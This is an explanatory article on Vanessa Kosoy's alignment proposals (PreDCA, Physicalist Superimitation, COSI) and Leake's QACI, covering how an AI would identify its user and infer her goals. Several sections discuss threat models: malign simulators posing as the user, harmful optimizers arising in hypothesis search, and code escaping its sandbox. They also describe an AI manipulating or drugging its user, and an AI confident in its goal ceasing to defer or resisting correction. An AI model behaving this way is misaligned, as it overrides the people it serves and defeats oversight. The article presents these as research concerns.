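Inferring beliefs along with goals would help in some cases. The measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the best combination of a utility function and a prior, after subtracting their joint complexity. If the man also refuses insurance and ignores warnings about his diet, a single false belief about risk could be a shorter explanation than three separate wishes. But inferring beliefs also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behavior, and a sufficiently contrived prior can justify any behavior, as in the earlier example of AIXI expecting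 no reward if it departed from a particular policy.

More evidence would also help. Kosoy's measure covers more than outward behavior, because an agent's policy includes how it uses its computer. She compares this use to conscious thoughts, and speculates that a mature version of the theory would treat some of a person's inner life the same way. An observer who could see the man's reasoning might find the false belief in it. But nobody has worked out how to apply the definition to a brain, and people also reason badly in systematic ways.

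Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about whether behavior can reveal goals, and she rejects the common complaint that people are too irrational to have a utility function. In her view, people recognize many of their errors as errors when they learn about them, which suggests that the errors are not part of their values. She adds that it makes sense to ask whether an AI is aligned with someone only if that person has more or less well-defined values. This is a good reason to model people as having goals, but it doesn't show that this rule will find the right ones.

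### What behavior leaves open

Even perfectly rational behavior does not determine a goal completely. Kosoy conjectured that if an AIXI-like agent is optimal for two utility functions, the two functions must agree near every possible history, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. A reader asked about changing the value of a strange position that a strong Go program never reaches, and Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated. If the agent never chooses some action, one can set the utility of everything after that action to 0, the lowest possible value, without changing the agent's best policy.

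Excluding untaken actions would not be enough to fix it. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes two utility functions that use different formulas to reward a long unbroken run of one observation from the start. If the prior makes repeating a certain action the most likely way to produce that run, always taking that action is best for both, even though neither function is a rescaled version of the other. This policy is so simple that it hardly counts as an agent, and the commenter had no similar example for a more complex one.

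The penalty for complexity settles some of these cases. If a goal for the Go program needs 15 extra bits to make an exception for one strange position, the rule gives that goal 1/32,768 of the weight of the same goal without the exception. But the number of bits depends on the programming language used to measure K. In a language with a short word for the 20 correct turns, the goal of taking exactly those turns could get more weight than the goal of leaving the maze. Kosoy doesn't expect a stable answer for a rock. She hopes for one when a program's score is so high that no reasonable change of language could change the answer.

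The gaps matter most when the observer is more capable than the program. An AI that helps a person will have options the person never had, and the person's past behavior is least informative about those. Kosoy therefore aims for the observer to act well according to U, rather than to recover U exactly. She once conjectured that if a program shows enough intelligence with respect to two different goals, the best policy for one must be nearly the best for the other. She later came to think her formal statement of this was wrong too, though a corrected version might hold.

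Any such result would probably be strongest for programs with a very high g, which need the least help because they already pursue their goals almost as well as possible. For a person, whose g is much lower, the AI's error about the goal could cancel out its greater skill in pursuing that goal.

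## Identifying the user's values: PreDCA and its successors

The ascription rule in the previous section assigns a goal to a given program. An AI meant to serve a person must first find that person among all the programs the universe runs. In 2022, Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a method for both steps. She later wrote that PreDCA depends critically on infra-Bayesian physicalism. She also called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

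Suppose Nadia, who lives alone with a cat, switches on an AI that can print characters on her screen and see her through a camera. Nobody has told it who she is or what she wants. PreDCA defines the AI's goal through a calculation under each of the AI's hypotheses about the universe. According to Tamsin Leake's summary, *PreDCA*, the AI can estimate the result as it would any other mathematical quantity, without literally carrying out the calculation.

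### Who could have stopped the AI

Let G be the AI's program. Another program H is a precursor of G if H could have followed some policy under which the universe would not run G. Nadia is a precursor because she could have left the switch alone. Her cat is one too, because it could have bitten through the power cable, and so are any distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago.

A program that exists only because of something the AI does is not a precursor. The AI looks for precursors without assuming that it follows any particular policy, so a chatbot that it might or might not start doesn't count as running.

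Kosoy pointed out a gap in the definition. To suppose that Nadia leaves the switch alone, the AI keeps only the contributions in its belief that fit this. If the hypothesis already implies that she presses the switch, only the contribution with zero weight everywhere remains, and the test gives no sensible answer. Kosoy suggested also testing coarser versions of the hypothesis that are not much more complex to describe. One of these might have the same laws of physics but leave open whether Nadia presses the switch. She called this a "soft" counterfactual, and listed possible gaps in the definition of precursors among her main concerns about the proposal.

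### Choosing the user among the precursors

Under the original proposal, the AI would have served every human precursor, including most of Nadia's ancestors. Kosoy then added a way to identify the user by how closely each program and the AI affect each other.

The measure is mutual information, which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the AI prints one of 16 characters at random, a choice worth 4 bits. We can ask how many of those bits show up in another program's observations within a minute. We can then suppose that the other program picks one of 16 actions at random, and ask how many of those bits reach the AI. The figures in the table are made up.

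| Program | Precursor? | AI's choice that reaches it | Its choice that reaches the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Yes | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Her cat | Yes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The engineer who wrote the AI, in another city | Yes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A chatbot that the AI has just started | No | 4 bits | 4 bits |

Nadia reads every character on the screen, but the camera misses some of what she does. Kosoy proposes fixing a short period after the start and choosing as the user the precursor with the strongest influence in both directions. Here that is Nadia, with at least 3 bits each way. The engineer had far more influence on the AI's existence but is not watching it now. Without the precursor test, the chatbot would be chosen as the user, and the AI could choose its own user by creating one.

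Kosoy also found a way to define these causal relationships within the theory by applying the bridge transform twice. The first application gives a belief about which programs are running. We then keep only the part of α that concerns a chosen set of programs, such as the AI's, treat that part as the physical state, and apply the transform again. The new manifest facts show which programs affect whether the chosen ones run and what they output. If the chosen set is the whole list, this returns all the programs that are running. Kosoy was not sure which of two ways to restrict α was correct.

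A second filter checks whether the candidate resembles a human. Its g, which measures how well a program pursues its goal, should be in the range expected for people. This should rule out the cat at one end and superintelligent aliens at the other. A rough model of the brain could also help. Kosoy said she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, because it needs knowledge from outside computer science.

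### Adopting her goal

The AI must also decide which program Nadia is. It could treat the light on her retinas as her input and her muscle contractions as her output, or it could draw the boundary around her brain or only her cortex. If a designer attached sensors to her muscles and told the AI to learn from them, it might end up serving the sensors. PreDCA selects the boundary and the program together. Infinitely many programs would have done everything Nadia has done so far, and the AI chooses the one with the highest g − K(U), the score from the previous section.

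PreDCA uses only Nadia's actions from before the AI existed. The AI can still draw conclusions about situations she never met, because a program that describes her also specifies what she would do in them. Two programs may match every choice she has made and differ about whether she would accept a job in Peru. If one of them is much better at pursuing a simple goal, the AI will use that program's choice.

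Each hypothesis may contain a slightly different Nadia, so the AI has to combine their goals. Suppose she wants her garden left wild under hypothesis A, which has weight 0.6, and mown under hypothesis B, which has weight 0.4.

| Plan | Her loss under A | Her loss under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it wild | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Mow it | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mow half | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ask her, then do what she says | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

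If the AI averages the losses, it asks the user, which tries her patience slightly. Kosoy also considered a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Her voting rule, the maximal lottery, always picks a plan that beats every other plan by a weighted majority, if there is one. Here that plan is to leave the garden wild, because it ranks first under A, which has more than half the weight. B would therefore have no effect on the choice, which seems a poor way to treat a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about what the user wants.

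Averaging also has a drawback. Once A has a weight above 0.95, leaving the garden wild has an expected loss below 0.05, and the AI stops asking. Kosoy called this the proposal's inherent "incorrigibility". An AI that is confident it has identified its user and her goal defers to her only as far as that goal requires. Kosoy suggested that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce the danger, because people could check the identification before relying on it.

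### Why the AI can use Nadia's loss function

Nadia has eyes and hands, while the AI has a camera and a screen, so if her loss were a function of her own actions and observations, the AI would need a translation to evaluate it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes one possible translation, which maps each of the AI's actions and observations to one of the user's. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives a similar account, with one function for actions and another for observations. But if Nadia enjoys coffee, the AI can satisfy the translated goal by receiving the inputs that correspond to drinking coffee, without Nadia getting any.

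A loss on elΓ, the set of pairs (y, α), needs no such translation. The AI calculates Lpol for its own policies using Nadia's loss instead of its own. If her goal is selfish, the source code in that loss is hers, so the AI gets a low loss when the universe runs her program on the taste of coffee, even though the AI has no sense of taste.

The handover is exact only if the ascription rule found the right loss. It also doesn't solve the earlier problem that simulating Nadia enjoying coffee may be easier than getting the real Nadia a cup.

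### No report to corrupt

In many designs, the user reports what she wants by pressing a reward button or answering questions, and the AI may gain by interfering with the report. PreDCA has no dedicated channel for such reports. The AI treats the user as part of the universe and infers her goal from everything it knows about her past. Anything she says about her wishes is further evidence of what she already wanted.

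Under each hypothesis, Nadia's goal was settled before the AI ran. If the AI drugs her so that she claims to love an untidy garden, or alters her brain so that she really does, its loss still depends on what she wanted beforehand. Changing her therefore does not reduce its loss unless her original goal favored the change. Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, commented on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the proposal gives an AI an "unhackable pointer to human values". This is a fair description of the design's aim, but whether the design achieves it depends on the definitions of precursor, user and goal, which no one has tested on a realistic model of a person.

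### Erased and forged traces

The AI has no direct access to the past. A reader of another summary of PreDCA objected that the AI would have to rely on things like photographs and the arrangement of someone's house, which an explosion could destroy or a forger could fake. The summary's author replied that a capable AI would reconstruct the whole past, not just look for a few clues, and that erasing or faking evidence leaves its own traces because everything in the physical world interacts with so much else. The reader accepted that there would be traces but asked whether there would be enough.

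Suppose a rival of Nadia's burns her diary and leaves a forged one in its place. A clever AI might notice that the ink is too fresh. But if two pasts would have left the same evidence, greater intelligence won't help the AI tell them apart. It would have to average over them, as it did with the garden.

Another argument in the summary is that an AI too weak to reconstruct the past would probably be too weak to do much harm. This is less convincing, because an AI could be excellent at engineering and still lack the evidence it needs about Nadia's wishes. The problem may be mild in her case, since she is alive and can answer questions, but it would be more serious if she died soon after switching the AI on.

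### A simulator that poses as the user

The first section described intelligent beings in a simpler universe who simulate an agent to influence what it believes. A physicalist AI has no bridge rule for them to exploit, but if their universe has simpler laws than ours, the AI may still give weight to the hypothesis that it is in their simulation. Under that hypothesis, the simulators are precursors, because they could have declined to run the simulation. If the AI identified one of them as the user, it would serve that simulator's goal. This could happen even if no simulators exist, as long as the AI takes the hypothesis seriously.

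Kosoy's first defense was to sort precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant, and discard every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. Humans would be benign, and the cat irrelevant. She expected this to also help against attacks in which a hostile program tempts the AI to run code that takes over its computer. If the AI discards the hypothesis that would have led it to run the code, the attack doesn't start.

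The classifier would have to be very accurate. If hypotheses with malign simulators together outweigh the ordinary ones by 1,000 to 1, and the classifier misses 1 per cent of them by weight, those it misses still outweigh the ordinary hypotheses by 10 to 1. Choosing the user by closeness would still require the classifier, since Kosoy thought a simulation might be arranged to make a malign agent count as the nearest one.

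Her second defense might make the classifier unnecessary. She conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. The conjecture resembles Robert Aumann's theorem about when Bayesian agents must agree.

The argument for it goes as follows:

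1. The AI observes Nadia closely, so anyone who wants to deceive the AI with a simulation has to simulate Nadia too.
2. If Nadia is a physicalist agent, she expects to experience any simulation that runs her program, even if its makers care only about the AI.
3. She should therefore find the simulation hypothesis about as likely as the AI does.
4. Under that hypothesis there is still a Nadia in front of the screen, so the AI identifies her as the user.

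The argument fails at the second step for Cartesian agents. If simulators have more reason to simulate an influential AI than an obscure woman like Nadia, a Cartesian AI will consider itself much more likely to be in a simulation than she considers herself. They can share their evidence and still disagree, because each has hypotheses about its own observations.

One objection is that the simulators might use a crude copy of Nadia, good enough for the camera but not for her to recognize as herself. Kosoy doubts that this would work, because the copy has to fool the AI indefinitely. If it did work, Kosoy would let the AI accept crude copies as users. That keeps the simulators from becoming the user, but the AI would then take its goal from the crude copy, and the simulators may have given that copy whatever wishes suited them.

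Kosoy was also unsure whether the conjecture needs the two agents to have similar goals. If it does, it risks being circular, because the AI would already have to share Nadia's goal to be sure of identifying her. Kosoy thought there might be a way to avoid this but did not give one.

### Harmful optimizers in the search for hypotheses

A learning process can produce a mesa-optimizer, a program that pursues a goal of its own. An AI under PreDCA learns which hypotheses to believe and then computes a policy from them. Kosoy suspects that the second step cannot produce a mesa-optimizer, because it involves no learning. If so, any mesa-optimizer would have to be part of a hypothesis, where it would look like a malign simulator, and the defenses against simulators would apply.

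Several readers thought this overlooked the search for hypotheses. A real AI can't check every hypothesis, so it must use shortcuts. A harmful program might arise among the shortcuts and steer the AI towards hypotheses that subtly misdescribe Nadia. It wouldn't be part of any single hypothesis, so discarding hypotheses wouldn't remove it.

Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that provably, or at least according to a well-supported conjecture, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than shortcuts of this kind. Such guarantees already exist for simpler methods, including support vector machines, which sort data into classes. One reader then asked whether PreDCA solves the problem only by assuming a perfect theory of learning.

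To a large extent it does. A convergence theorem would answer the objection, but nobody has proved one for physicalist agents. The algorithm would also have to converge in a reasonable time on hypotheses as rich as a universe with Nadia in it. The proposal therefore describes what a learning theory would need to deliver, and it does not protect an AI trained by present methods. Kosoy herself noted that the line between learning and planning is often unclear in modern reinforcement learning. She would count any learned estimate of a situation's value as part of the hypothesis.

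The guarantee would also have to cover computations with side effects, such as code that exploits a hardware fault. Kosoy hopes to give the AI a prior under which most programs are harmless but a few are not. The AI will not compute anything if the prior is too pessimistic, and may run a program that escapes if it is too optimistic.

### Values that ought to change

Leake describes the user as an "instant-agent", a person at the moment before the AI starts. This stops the AI from manipulating Nadia's values, but it also means that later changes in her values don't change the AI's goal. If Nadia eats meat without qualms when she switches the AI on, and comes to think it is wrong after ten years of reading and argument, the AI will still pursue the values she had at the start.

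A partial reply is that the AI works with Nadia's program, which includes how she would respond to arguments she has not yet heard. If she already wants to act on whatever she would conclude after honest reflection, the AI has a reason to help her reflect and then respect the result. This reply depends on the ascription rule finding that wish in her behavior. Someone who has never thought about changing her mind may show little sign of the wish, and because the rule favors simple goals, it could assign her one that doesn't allow for second thoughts.

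Nadia may not have a single goal even at one moment. People often prefer an early night when they plan their week but a late film when the evening comes. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes starting with the simplest model, a person with one goal, and extending it only if it proves inadequate. She adds that a person's successive selves might cooperate so well that they behave like a single agent.

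### What monotonicity meant for the proposal

Suppose Nadia would hate for anyone to simulate people in agony. No physicalist loss in the 2021 theory could express this. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers three ways to combine a model of the user with a design for the AI.

| Model of Nadia | Design of the AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalist | Physicalist | The rule can't ascribe to her a wish that a program not run |
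| Cartesian | "Transcartesian", which gives Nadia the privileged place in the universe | The mathematics was only a sketch |
| Cartesian | Physicalist | Her aversion is lost when the AI translates her goal into a physicalist loss |

Kosoy thought the third combination might not do much damage, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run the simulations that Nadia hates. This argument is weak if the AI tests its plans on detailed models of people.

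The conservative bridge transform in the 2025 revision removes the difficulties in the first and third rows. Kosoy added notes to her article saying that monotonicity now seemed to have a satisfactory solution. The choice between the rows is still open. The argument for agreement with the AI applies directly only if Nadia is a physicalist agent, and it is not obvious that people are.

### Asking hypothetical questions instead

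Leake thought it was hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would capture the part of a person's mind whose goals we want an AI to follow. She proposed question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), which would use a person's considered answers instead of a goal inferred from behavior.

In Nadia's case, the AI first sends her a large file of random text, called the "question". She thinks for a day and sends back a file with her answer, and the AI does nothing else until it arrives. The AI's goal refers to what she would have answered if the file had contained something different. The first hypothetical file might ask for a mathematical description of human values. A second hypothetical Nadia receives the first one's answer and improves on it, and so on, until one of them writes an agreed phrase to show that she has finished. The final answer could be a refined version of PreDCA.

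QACI also relies on a person who existed before the AI began to act, so the AI can't change the answers by changing her. The AI still has to identify the two files in its model of the universe and work out the counterfactuals, possibly with infra-Bayesian physicalism. QACI avoids the ascription rule, at least at first, but depends heavily on what a person can achieve in a chain of single days. If each day had a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error that nobody later corrected, a chain of 100 days would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such errors. Leake's suggestions for strengthening the process include longer intervals, more people and parallel chains that check each other.

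A detailed simulation of each day might contain a conscious Nadia, whose welfare would then matter. Leake answers that if the process leads to a good goal, that goal will cover the AI's own computations and give it a reason not to run harmful ones. Rough guesses about what she would write might also be enough.

### Physicalist Superimitation

By 2023, Kosoy had renamed PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" and changed its specification. To superimitate someone is to pursue their goals significantly better than they do.

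| | PreDCA (2022) | Physicalist Superimitation (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Agents that could have prevented the AI from running | All agents |
| Choice of user | Closeness of causal effect and a rough model of a human | A short, tight causal loop with the AI early in its history |
| Hypotheses discarded | Those with a malign precursor | Those with no user or more than one |
| Main defense against simulators | A classifier, with agreement suggested later | The agreement conjecture |
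| Combining the goals | A normalized sum or a vote | Prior expected utility, possibly followed by bargaining |

For the causal loop, Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with its user, as in Nadia's case. The designers have to make sure that no other agent is in the room and correctly set the threshold for what counts as an agent. The cat might count as one, so Nadia should probably keep it out of the room. Kosoy compares the risk to *The Fly*, a film in which an insect gets into a scientist's experiment with him.

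The bargaining step is meant to allow trade between the possible users. The AI first finds the policy with the highest expected utility, then infers each possible user's beliefs and goals. It then looks for a policy that improves on the first by these users' standards, using a rule from John Nash that maximizes the product of their gains. The main specification covers a single user and leaves groups of people for later, although Kosoy speculates that the AI itself might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation.

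The new version also deals with how the AI can do better than Nadia. It needs a definite advantage, because errors about her goal may cancel out its greater skill. Kosoy considered giving it more actions and observations, or letting it act alongside Nadia while seeing everything she sees. In the second case, a goal defined on what Nadia sees gives the AI a reason to feed her pleasant illusions. Kosoy prefers to give the AI a better computer, so that it can run calculations that Nadia would have found useful but could not do.

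### What the AI would have to optimize

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also proposes a test of success, under which an AI is approximately aligned with its user if it approximately optimizes the expected value of her utility function according to her own beliefs. The AI ought to know more than she does, and it can still learn if it starts from her beliefs. If Nadia thinks there is an even chance that her well is contaminated, the AI can start from the same probability, test the water and act on the result, as she would have wanted.

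An AI with her goal but very different initial beliefs could still do something she would consider mad. For instance, it might be convinced that the well exists only in a simulation whose makers reward flooding. To pass the test, the AI therefore needs both the right goal, which depends on the ascription rule, and compatible beliefs, which depend on the agreement conjecture.

Even if the conjecture is true, Nadia's prior may not be close enough to the one her AI's designers chose. This shouldn't matter much when mistakes are reversible, because both she and the AI will eventually learn the truth. But some mistakes, such as drinking a lethal dose of poison, are irreversible, and an AI with a slightly different prior could take a risk that Nadia would have refused. Kosoy suggests that the specification may need to rely more on the user's inferred beliefs.

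The test does not require the AI to accept correction. Kosoy considers corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct or shut down an AI, an unnatural concept that is hard to make precise, and she is pessimistic about approaches that rely on it. A weaker form might be feasible, such as a rule against catastrophic mistakes made in ignorance. Without a requirement to accept correction, safety depends heavily on the proofs, because an AI that had misidentified Nadia's goal would have little reason to let her fix the error.

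### Computational superimitation and the conditions for using it

Kosoy later renamed the proposal again, to computational superimitation (COSI). She describes this in her notes to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* as a new name for the same protocol. The substantive change is to the underlying theory, which is now called formal computational realism and no longer needs the monotonicity principle.

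All three versions are informal. The plan in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts with a general theory of agents, including guarantees about learning with limited computing power and a sound way to tell which programs are agents. The next step is a toy model of the protocol that is rigorous but makes unrealistic assumptions. Researchers could use it to try to prove that the AI meets the test of alignment. They would then make the assumptions more realistic, perhaps beginning with an AI that has unlimited computation and ending with one whose running time grows only moderately with the length of its hypotheses. The implementation would come last and could resemble the model only loosely, as long as its builders could show that the differences didn't matter.

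Progress depends on a few people. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application by Kosoy, sought money to hire a third researcher for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). It calls Physicalist Superimitation one candidate for a protocol that researchers could prove effective under clear assumptions. Ogren thinks some variant could eventually be provably aligned, given assumptions about human psychology, but he expects better ideas to emerge. He values the proposal mainly as a proof of concept that basic questions about agents can lead to new approaches to alignment.

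In a 2026 exchange, another writer said that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped that Kosoy and a colleague would not decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence. Kosoy answered for herself and CORAL that she does hope to build one based on COSI or a descendant of it, but only when four conditions hold:

- The theory is much more developed.
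- Theoretical work supports the assumptions. Researchers should have reduced them to a simple core, studied their consequences in detail, and connected them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
- Experiments support them too, on scaled-down systems that researchers examine with tools derived from the theory.
- Waiting for stronger evidence is not feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to pause.

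She said the group would welcome thoughtful criticism and would support a global moratorium that applied to its own work. Without a moratorium, the group does not promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come. It would therefore judge for itself whether its conditions had been met, at the time when the fourth condition put it under the most pressure to decide that they had.
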